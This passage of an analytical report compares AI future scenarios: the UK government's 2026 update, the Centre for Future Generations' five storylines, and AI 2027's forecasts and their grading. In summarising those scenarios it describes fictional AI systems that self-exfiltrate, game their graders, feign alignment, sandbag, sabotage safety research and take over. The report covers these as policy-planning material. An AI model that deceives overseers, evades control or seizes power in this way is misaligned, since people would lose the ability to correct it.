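| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

### An adapted set

For the update, the Government Office for Science adapted four of its old scenarios and added one, although it rewrote the text of all five. Annex C pairs four of the new scenarios with old ones and explains why particular scores were "raised" or "lowered", and the landing page calls the new report an updated version of the old one. According to the executive summary, the new scenarios "use the same methodology" as the old ones, but the office does not appear to have gone through all the combinations again, of which there would have been 64 with six factors. Chapter 2 describes the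 exclusions, the shortlist of 13 and the vote only for the original set. For the update, it describes a review of the factors, new evidence, new definitions of the extremes, workshops and peer review.

Half of the scores for the four adapted scenarios did not change, and Open Frontier differs from its predecessor only in its capability score. Annex C explains six of the ten changes, but one explanation incorrectly lists access in Slow Burn as 2 instead of 3. Equal scores can describe different worlds because the scale has moved. In 2023 the low extreme for capability was a system that answers requests under human supervision. That description was out of date in less than three years, because by 2026 companies already had agents that could complete long tasks with little help. A score of 1 now describes AI that writes nearly all code.

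The office dropped "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and merged its themes into Take-Off because it overlapped with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". Yet experts had helped to select these two scenarios for their diversity. Their scores on the five factors differed by a total of 11 points, and only one of the other nine pairs differed by more. The two overlapped in subject, since both were about AI that people might fail to control, but the risk came from open-source agents in one and from a few companies' systems in the other.

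Take-Off kept the companies. Open Frontier kept some of the open-source storyline, including the rogue systems and criminal users, but moved it to the slow trajectory. Two of the 2023 scenarios combined open access with average or high capability, but none of the new ones do. The merger also removed the only future with very capable AI and low use. The 2026 update acknowledges that such a future is possible but generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption.

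Take-Off has also moved closer to the takeover stories. In the earlier version, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", the worry was that nobody could test such a general system in every situation, and the safety score was 4. Take-Off has a deceptive system with accidental goals, a race between rivals and a safety score of 1. On Clarke and Martin's variables, this is a rapid takeover, still incomplete in 2030, by one leading system with an inner alignment failure. The office may have reached this storyline through the research on deception and power-seeking cited in its evidence annex, so the similarity doesn't prove that it borrowed a plot.

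In 2023, one of the four parts of the geopolitical uncertainty was whether cooperation on climate change would carry over to AI. The 2026 list drops climate but keeps international cooperation, conflict and supply chains. Energy still matters in the new storylines, but mainly as a limit on AI. In Augmented Growth, for example, power grids expand too slowly to meet demand from data centres. The scenarios do not spell out how AI would affect emissions.

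### Leaving out UK policy and probabilities

Both editions leave out new action by the UK government so that departments can use the scenarios to test policies. A department considering a retraining programme, for example, can add it to a scenario and ask what would change. This also meant that the first set had no largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action.

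By 2026 the office wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, so it added the Augmented Growth scenario. This scenario does not quite follow the rule, because it relies on safety standards agreed by allies, including the Five Eyes countries, and the report's glossary lists the UK as one of the Five Eyes. Its optimistic outcome therefore still depends partly on government action, as the experts had said it would.

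The rule makes the scenarios useful as tests but less complete as accounts of the future. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests, AI is the decisive political issue and tax revenue is falling. A real government would respond, and its response would affect jobs and adoption. The storyline ends before that response, so each department has to work out the response and its effects itself.

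The office also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep, and that the real future will probably mix elements of several scenarios. Without probabilities, officials can't dismiss a scenario by pointing to a low number, but they also have no guidance on which scenarios to prioritise when money is short. A department that can prepare properly for only two may choose the two that feel familiar.

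The report does contain some expectations. One of its key findings is that the frontier market is "expected to remain highly concentrated", yet in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. An attentive official could infer that the report treats Open Frontier as less likely than the other scenarios. A rough ranking with reasons would have been clearer than these hints.

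### One baseline for every department

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, says in her foreword that she wants the scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. They are deliberately broad, and departments can add detail for their own field. The report recommends three exercises: working backwards from a future the government wants, testing a policy in all five scenarios, and asking what an unexpected shock would do.

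The foreword also states that departments have used the scenarios to test policies, but the report describes only one case, at the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed high capability because its main question was how the UK would use advanced AI. It reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for health and care. For example, cooperation came to include whether the UK builds or buys its AI. The department then chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used the transcripts to refine the scenarios.

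The office had earlier commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the first five scenarios with members of the public, who put safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. None of the five scenarios described a favourable future, which may explain part of that result.

The health case shows why a common baseline is attractive. The department didn't have to invent its own scenarios, and other departments can understand its results. If the Treasury estimated tax revenue in the Transformation Economy scenario and the health department estimated how many people would need care, both would assume the same unemployment, so ministers could compare the two estimates. If each had written its own scenarios, the Treasury might be planning for mass unemployment and the health department for a shortage of workers, possibly without anyone noticing.

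The health department assumed high capability and so dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare. A hospital plan could work in all three remaining scenarios and still fail because patients don't want the technology. If other departments also leave out the slow trajectory, the government will have no plan for disappointing progress, even though its five scenarios include it.

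The five scenarios leave out some futures, whichever ones a department chooses. None would prompt the Home Office to prepare for AI that outperforms experts at almost everything and that anyone can download, because in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. None would prompt the Treasury to prepare for highly capable AI that few firms adopt, either. Departments that share a set of scenarios can all overlook such a future, and the agreement between their plans will look reassuring, whereas a department with its own scenarios might have thought of it and warned the others. The shock exercise offers some protection, but only if officials think of the right shock.

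Consistency matters most when departments have to combine their numbers, and a common set of scenarios serves that purpose better than separate sets would. Because the common set has blind spots, each department could test its plans against all five scenarios and then against one of its own that the baseline leaves out. The health department, for example, might add a future in which AI can do nearly everything a hospital needs but patients still refuse it.

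## Five futures from 512 combinations: the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five stories about AI from mid-2025 onwards, each with two endings. Its authors work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and wrote the scenarios for policymakers. Like the UK office, they used morphological analysis, but they started with nine factors instead of five and also removed futures they considered plausible. The think tank published its exclusion rules, so outsiders can redo much of the count.

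### From 25 parameters to nine

The Centre for Future Generations team worked from August 2024 to April 2025, writing its own storylines but taking ideas from older projects. It credits Shell's 2025 energy scenarios for showing how shortages and geopolitics can speed up or hold back a technology, and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways for the idea of placing AI within wider patterns of governance and inequality. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a single storyline from 2021, suggested parameters such as the supply of computing power.

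The Centre first drew up a list of 25 parameters, although the published tables contain only 22. Each parameter needed "decision relevance", meaning that a change in it could alter major decisions, for example by redirecting billions in investment. The team then cut the list to nine by filtering for "causal independence". It dropped upstream parameters, which matter mainly because they influence another parameter, and downstream ones, which mostly follow from another.

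The team kept automated AI research as a parameter and dropped the "data wall", a shortage of good text for training AI models, because it was upstream of automated research. If developers cannot get past the data wall, they will probably not manage to automate AI research. The team treated job loss as downstream, reasoning that unemployment depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the automated research parameter partly captures.

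The decision about job loss is harder to defend. The UK office later made labour displacement a separate factor, and two of its scenarios combine the same AI capability with very different effects on employment. The nine remaining parameters are not fully independent either. The team notes that powerful open-weight models make it harder for any one developer to stay far ahead.

Each of the nine has only two states, yes and no:

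| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the work |
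| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computing work) |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
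| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

### Working the count

Nine parameters with two states give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of states to exclude, and published four rules, which remove every combination that contains:

- no automated research and no scalable alignment;
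- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement;
- powerful open-weight models and no guardrails;
- an escalating rivalry and no automated research.

The rules fall into groups that share no parameters, so the number of combinations left in each group can be multiplied to get the total. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. The rules allow all four with automated research but only one of the four without it, which leaves five. The front-runner rule leaves seven of eight combinations, and the open-weight rule leaves three of four. No rule involves economically useful agents, so both states remain. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2, or 210 combinations.

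The published rules therefore remove 302 futures, and the team has to use its judgement to reduce the other 210 to about ten. Strangely, in 84 of the 210, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do a routine office task. Another rule could have removed these 84, but that would still have left 126, far more than ten.

The rules also skew the set towards fast progress. Automated research occurs in half of the original 512 combinations but in 168 of the 210 that remain, or 80 per cent, because two of the four rules remove only futures without it. The first theme that CFG lists as "discovered" through the project is the possibility that AI will accelerate its own progress, but the team had built much of that theme into the exercise before writing any stories.

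### Errors in the rules

The rule about open-weight models is coded the wrong way round. The team explains that it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. The code beside this explanation instead excludes open-weight models combined with *failed* guardrails, which would remove the futures in which misuse happens. One of the published endings, Decentralised Mayhem, is about such misuse, so the explanation is probably right and the code wrong. Correcting the code does not change the total, since either version removes one of the four combinations of these two parameters. Even the corrected code would be inexact, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, whose safeguards could work perfectly while criminals misuse an open model.

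The team also defines the "narrow US lead" in two incompatible ways. In the list of parameters, it means that the US is *less* than a year ahead of China, but in the explanation of the rule about front-runners, it means that the US is *at least* a year ahead. Suppose an American company leads everyone by 18 months. By the first definition, the US lead isn't narrow, and the rule correctly treats a narrow lead and an American front-runner as incompatible. By the second, the US lead would be narrow even though the company is the front-runner, so the rule would delete an ordinary future. The rule therefore makes sense only with the first definition. Even then, it seems to delete futures in which a Chinese company is the clear front-runner, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead.

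The team justifies the rule about alignment by saying that misalignment matters less while AI remains weak. That would justify ignoring the alignment parameter in slow futures, but the rule, taken literally, deletes the slow futures in which nobody has solved alignment and keeps those in which somebody has. It would probably also delete the team's own slow scenario, the Plateau, in which AI systems keep tricking the software that grades them. Ignoring the parameter would have made more sense and left the same number of combinations.

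The team wrote and revised the stories by hand, so none of this undermines them. But it does show that the count had little influence on the stories. If the team had generated its scenarios mechanically from the published code, it would have lost at least one of its ten endings.

### From 210 to ten

To reduce the remaining combinations to a readable number, the team looked for groups that told a similar story and asked which of them policymakers most needed. It started the arms-race group with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Adding an escalating rivalry leaves 12 of the 210 combinations, which differ in whether alignment is solved, whether agents are useful, and what happens with open-weight models and guardrails. If a difference did not change what the group meant for policy, the team moved it into another scenario instead of writing a separate one.

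Whether anyone has solved alignment seems to matter a great deal in an arms race. If AI systems obey the countries that own them, the main danger is war between those countries; otherwise, both could lose to their own systems. The published Arms Race mentions that neither country has a plan for controlling superhuman AI, but its endings concern war and peace between humans. An AI takeover happens only in Take-off. Readers can therefore recognise the dangers of an arms race and a takeover without seeing how one could lead to the other.

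The team says it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind but wanted ten at most. With 210 combinations and ten narratives, each narrative has to represent 21 combinations on average. The team did not publish which combinations belong to which narrative, and its description of the arms-race example has an ellipsis where the parameter values should be.

### Removing futures that could happen

The Centre for Future Generations could exclude a future for being inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Morphological analysis usually excludes combinations only for inconsistency. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of future technology that could be detectable from far away in space, follows the usual rule. Its researchers scored every pair of states from 0 to 3 for consistency and rejected pairs that scored 0 or 1. They used arguments from a language model to help them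 but made the judgements themselves.

The rule about open-weight models excludes futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. The team says such futures are possible, but left them out as less relevant to policy and to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is a reasonable choice for an official who has to prepare for cyberattacks, but one deciding whether to ban open-weight models needs to know what would be lost if the misuse never came. The threshold for large-scale misuse is also very high, at over a million deaths, economic damage above 100 billion or a shift of more than 3 per cent in election outcomes, so the rule would exclude many futures with some crime but no disaster of that size.

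The team did not follow this exclusion in practice. In the Agent Economy ending, Europe requires publicly funded models to be open-weight, users can switch from American agents to open ones that are only slightly worse, and no large-scale misuse follows. The storyline does not give the size of the open models, but the largest American training runs are expected to exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by then, so a competitive open model would probably be above the 10²⁷ threshold.

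The Centre for Future Generations rules out an arms race without automated research as implausible, arguing that governments will not feel enough urgency to take over AI companies while progress is slow. This is believable if AI disappoints in every respect, but AI could become very good at hacking before it can do research, and that alone would give governments reason to compete. The Centre's own Arms Race scenario begins this way. In mid-2026 an American company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in common software, and the president starts a secret state project. AI agents greatly speed up research only after late 2027, so for over a year the scenario is in a state that the rule excludes.

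The scale of investment also makes the rule look doubtful. The team counts investments above $10 billion as one sign of an escalating rivalry, and its background chapter mentions a Chinese state plan worth about €130 billion. The American case is less clear, because the government announced Stargate, OpenAI's enormous data-centre project, but private investors finance it. Large spending shows that governments can make AI a priority before research is automated, perhaps because they expect it to be, though it doesn't by itself prove that a country is racing for a decisive advantage. The team would have done better to keep this combination and give it a storyline.

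One of the main conclusions of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The report supports this by arguing that existing technology is already enough to change how people work. All five of its scenarios are disruptive, but this isn't further evidence for the conclusion, because the team chose parameters and scenarios for their importance to major decisions and didn't assign them probabilities.

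### Five storylines with two endings each

The team drafted the stories year by year. Where two of them had similar early years, it gave them the same opening until some event separated them. In the published set, each pair of endings also shares an opening, which lasts from about a year and a half in Big AI to about four and a half years in Take-off:

| Scenario | Shared storyline | Where the endings separate | Ending A | Ending B |
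|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and money run short, and AI settles into narrow uses | Mid-2027, with one last giant training run | A Bright Winter: the run disappoints, and cheap, modest AI spreads | Decentralised Mayhem: the run succeeds, and hackers later exploit a rival open model |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable agents | Early 2027, when the US restricts open models | The Agent Economy: Europe keeps open alternatives alive | Silicon Blackmail: Europe depends on companies that can threaten to leave |
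| Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself out of its company's control, and governments begin to cooperate | Early 2029, with the success or failure of alignment research | Licensed Utopia: a treaty allows licensed companies to continue | Unstable Pause: a US–China agreement weakens under competition |
| Arms Race | The US and China set up secret state projects | Mid-2028, when China moves against Taiwan | Hot War: China invades | Multipolar World: a blockade leads to a tense truce |
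| Take-off | AI systems take over AI research | Early 2030, when it starts to matter whether they are aligned | The Cognitive Revolution: abundance, with humans hardly in charge | Loss of Control: the AI systems seize power |

The endings are easy to compare because they share their earlier years. In the Plateau, for instance, the world of 2029 depends on whether a single training run works. In Take-off, by contrast, people see the same events up to 2030 in both endings, but in one the AI systems still act broadly in line with human welfare, and in the other they have been pretending to for years. This presents the problem of deceptive AI well, because an official could not tell from the visible history which ending to expect.

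The team chose morphological analysis partly because it can handle more than two factors. However, the team presented the finished scenarios to readers on a map with only two axes, the speed of progress and how far a few developers control it. Özcan and colleagues admit that these axes are "not precisely defined". The map also leaves out some of the most important differences between scenarios. Diplomacy and Arms Race, for example, both have fairly fast progress but differ in whether the US and China cooperate.

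The stories connect technology with politics and economics better than with the environment. In Arms Race, an electricity shortage slows the construction of American data centres, which adds to the president's fear of China. Export controls deprive China of chips, making Taiwan a more attractive target. Each development limits or causes another, as it should in an integrated scenario. In the Plateau, Europeans worry that data centres will conflict with their climate targets, but the worry doesn't change what happens next. None of the nine parameters concerns the environment.

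### What the experts changed

The team collected comments from experts in academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. It reports 20 experts, but the appendix names 18, including three of the think tank's own senior fellows. Some of the experts also advised or wrote other scenario projects. One reviewer was Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story had given the team ideas for parameters, so his approval of those parameters would not be fully independent support. The experts received a draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some added comments until April 2025.

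The expert reviewers had their clearest influence on Arms Race. The team had assumed that state-backed competition over AI would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long, hostile standoff. The team considered both outcomes important for policy and made them the scenario's two endings. Analysing the 512 combinations could not have produced this choice, because none of the nine parameters covers whether war breaks out.

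### Numbers fitted to the stories

After writing the storylines, the team added yearly figures for the largest training run and for AI's ability to do AI research. It started from an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2024 and gave each scenario a growth rate that suited its story: 2.5 times a year for the Plateau, 3 for Big AI, 3.25 for Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 for Take-off. For comparison, the team gives a rate of 3.4 for the leading company in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the company starts with a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and later has data centres that can train one with 10²⁸.

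All the rates also decline over time, because the team expects shortages of power, chips and data. The team estimates in its background chapter that the computing used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even the scenario with runaway progress therefore starts with computing growing more slowly than it already had.

The figures for Take-off have the largest training run growing 3.5 times a year, but its story assumes growth of more than five times a year. At 3.5 times, without any slowdown, the largest run would reach about 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028. In the story, the leading models have passed 10²⁹ by that summer. At exactly five times, the largest run would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁹ by the middle of 2028. Some of the difference in compute may come from different ways of counting, since the story includes several later rounds of training and the team's figures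 cover the largest single run.

The team measured research ability with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 equals a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The team added roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in fast ones. Take-off begins with a much bigger jump, to 1.21 in 2025. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was also 1.21.

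The team calls these figures descriptions and advises readers to compare the curves instead of relying on single values. This is sensible, but comparing the curves cannot test the stories, because the team had already decided that Take-off would rise faster than the Plateau. To test the stories with numbers, the team would have had to calculate how much power and how many chips would be available, and then change any story that needed more. Such a calculation would reveal problems like the mismatch over Take-off.

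### The first two years

The team stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, so even their first steps were predictions. The Plateau and Take-off scenarios are the best pair to check against what happens, because their predictions for 2026 differ so much.

In the Plateau scenario, specialised agents become popular during 2025, and by mid-2026 coding agents are routine in software teams. But money for large data centres becomes scarce, and by late 2026 progress has levelled off. In the Take-off scenario, capable agents are already in wide use by the end of 2025. A new generation in February 2026 can build complex software in hours, and by the middle of the year AI has doubled the pace at which the leading American companies improve their algorithms. Their overall progress is only 1.5 times faster because they lack the computing power to run enough experiments.

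In June 2026 the Government Office for Science stated that the most advanced AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity. Coding agents spread in both Take-off and the Plateau, so this is weak evidence for one over the other, although "transformed" sounds more like Take-off. Investment is a better test. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes McLean, the UK's chief scientific adviser, as saying that AI investment and adoption have "significantly expanded" since 2023. A comparison with 2023 could hide a recent dip, but she describes nothing like the Plateau's investment drought. The Plateau was wrong about investment, and the standstill it describes for late 2026 now looks very unlikely.

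Take-off has been more accurate so far, but AI also improves quickly in Diplomacy and Arms Race during these years. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore evidence against the Plateau, but it doesn't show which of the faster scenarios is right or whether AI has made research inside the companies 1.5 times faster. The rest of Take-off depends on that acceleration continuing.

Another event of 2026 resembles a step in Arms Race. According to ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026), the American government in June 2026 blocked European access to Fable, a model made by Anthropic. In Arms Race, the US threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe in 2027, during a dispute over sanctions and its secret state project. The reported block came about a year before the fictional threat, and an official who had prepared only for the Plateau and Take-off would not have expected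 it.

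## AI 2027 and its comparison with AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*. It follows a single path, whereas the Centre for Future Generations described ten endings, and it proceeds month by month once it reaches 2027. Their stated aim is "predictive accuracy", which makes the text a forecast as well as a scenario, and they have since graded it against events. In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that argues AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, members of both groups co-wrote an article on what they agree on.

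### One storyline, written twice

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, the August 2021 blog post *What 2026 looks like*, which covered AI over the following five years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues introduce *AI 2027* with his admission that he had meant to continue the earlier scenario to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

In his 2021 post, written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, that the US would restrict chip exports to China, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some errors. He expected the export restrictions in 2024 and the first AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated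 propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, rewrote AI 2027 in a livelier style, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's record is still good, but it is only one forecast.

The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from over 100 people. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, says that hundreds of people took part in the exercises. The team also prepared separate forecasts of computing power, when AI could automate coding (the timelines forecast), how fast progress would be after that (the take-off forecast), what goals AI systems might acquire, and how well companies could protect their models from theft.

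AI 2027 rests on less evidence the further it goes. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 of the story, AI begins to speed up AI research, so the old trends no longer apply, and the team thinks progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described. By autumn 2027, the team is guessing at the strategies of machines more capable than people, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

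### How research speed drives the plot

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which mainly uses its AI to build better AI. A progress multiplier measures how much the AI speeds up this work. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Leading model | Multiplier | How the model helps to build the next one |
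|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Writes code under close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Produces training data and runs experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Takes over all coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Does most of the research in large teams of copies |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outperforms every human researcher |

The forecasters dated each milestone by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it from the previous one, then dividing that time by a multiplier for how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people two years, OpenBrain needs about ten weeks with a multiplier of 10. If the resulting model raises the multiplier to 50, another two-year step takes about two weeks. The estimate for people alone matters as much as the multiplier, because a step that would have taken them ten years still takes about ten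 weeks with a multiplier of 50.

AI 2027 does include some limits on how fast AI progress speeds up. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person, yet its algorithms improve only four times faster, because experiments still take time and each additional coder helps less. This multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

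In AI 2027, faster research drives the politics. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027 because it triples the speed of research. By August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has a research multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25 and is two months behind. OpenBrain makes just over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, so both governments treat the gap as decisive. Speed also weakens supervision, since people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-4 learns in training to appear honest wherever nobody can verify its claims, and it starts to sabotage research that might expose it.

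OpenBrain's safety researchers find only indirect evidence. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to fail on purpose. Somebody leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. In October the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

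AI 2027 is an integrated scenario for technology, economics and politics, because pausing would mean losing ground in the race and not pausing makes the technical problem worse. The environment plays no part in the plot before the October decision.

### Two endings and a misleading title

In the "race" ending the committee carries on and AI takes over, while in the "slowdown" ending it shelves Agent-4 and humans stay in control. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wanted a more hopeful ending, so they asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same point in the story. Because the team wrote the endings to answer different questions, having two of them does not imply that each has an even chance. The team prefers slowing down to racing, but warns that the slowdown ending is not its policy advice.

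The year in the title has caused similar confusion. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. To take invented figures, someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent and 2029 10 per cent, and spread the other 55 over many later years. The most likely year would then be 2027, even though AGI would probably arrive after 2029. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note explaining this.

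### The dispute over the timelines model

The timelines forecast relies heavily on time horizons, measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it can complete with a given reliability. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential. For example, going from one-hour tasks to tasks of about one working year takes 11 doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the total is 66 months. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 41 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 60 months. The choice of curve can therefore determine the forecast regardless of recent data.

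The main published criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025). He objected that no data supported the superexponential curve and that the model as a whole had hardly any empirical validation. He also found that a graph the team had shared on social media did not show a typical result of its model. In another part of the forecast, the team had fitted a curve to scores on a set of research tasks but then used its own judgement to set the date.

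Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, apologised for the graph and dropped one argument for superexponential growth. He agreed that the particular curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the general idea, arguing that a system that can do century-long tasks probably lacks little needed for thousand-year ones, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require new skills. By then he had updated the model, which he called the least bad one available. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the version, but it still gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of one by the end of 2027.

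*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different standards for how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. That is fair, since no model of an unprecedented event can rely on past data alone. But titotal was right about the more important point, which is that the AI 2027 forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgement, so their model mostly shows what that judgement implies. The model can reveal contradictions in their views, but it is not independent evidence for an early date, even if it is the least bad model available.

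In July 2025 the team moved its median forecast later by 1.5 years, and in December it corrected the graph. AI Futures Project published a new model on 31 December. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead say that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast, partly because nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation. They now combine time horizons with AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

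A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift at which AI can replace a company's human coders, and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, the time until AI can replace those coders is *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)). Kokotajlo's estimates are 2, 20 and five months, which give 21 months. He considers 1.04 something like a lower bound for today's uplift, and staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own at 4 on average. Using those figures for *u* instead gives 44 and 13 months, respectively. This method is easier to understand than the old one, and anyone can see which number to dispute, but it depends on uplift, which nobody has measured well.

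### Grading the forecast for pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what happened. For each of 15 numerical predictions, they estimated how fast the real quantity had changed relative to the scenario. Overall, they found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year. It reached 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's time horizon grew as fast as in a typical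 run of the original model, but a third more slowly than the faulty graph showed.

The average depends on how the graders weight these results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. This sensible choice lowered their own forecast's score. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, is more favourable. It credits a model released in late September 2025 with 82 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, only three points below the forecast and a month late. It also gives an earlier model higher scores than the official grading does, probably because it counts results for which the model had extra computing power.

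AI's contribution to research speed scored especially badly. One of the graders at AI Futures Project told a reader that the scenario's starting estimate had been too high because the team did not yet know about a METR trial in which open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The team's estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. Another exchange, on the blog Second Thoughts, shows that the low score is mostly due to this correction of the starting estimate, not to slower growth since.

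In the 2026 timelines update, the team estimates that progress is running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo uses 75 per cent for his own forecast. The team had also removed old predictions and split one measure into two, so part of the rise from 65 per cent may come from these changes. The team thinks the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looks wrong, because the team knows of no sign that the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much AI would matter to the public. AI could replace human coders at the leading company by mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or by early 2028 at 60 per cent.

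Grading the pace means measuring how quickly the world is following the story while assuming that it is following it. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, so somebody who rejected the entire plot of 2027 could have made most of them. Agent-4's deception, the theft by China and the rise of the multiplier from 4 to 50 in six months have not been graded yet. Averaging also treats all the measures as equally informative, although the take-off depends on one of them, research speed, which scored badly and has poor data. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether a take-off would begin in 2027.

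### The case for a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* makes an argument without a storyline or characters. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why powerful technologies take decades to transform an economy, and why AI should too. They separate three processes that people tend to merge when they talk about the speed of AI: improving what models can do (capability), turning those abilities into useful products (application), and spreading those products as people and organisations change how they work (diffusion). The three move at different speeds, and diffusion is slow because institutions have to adapt.

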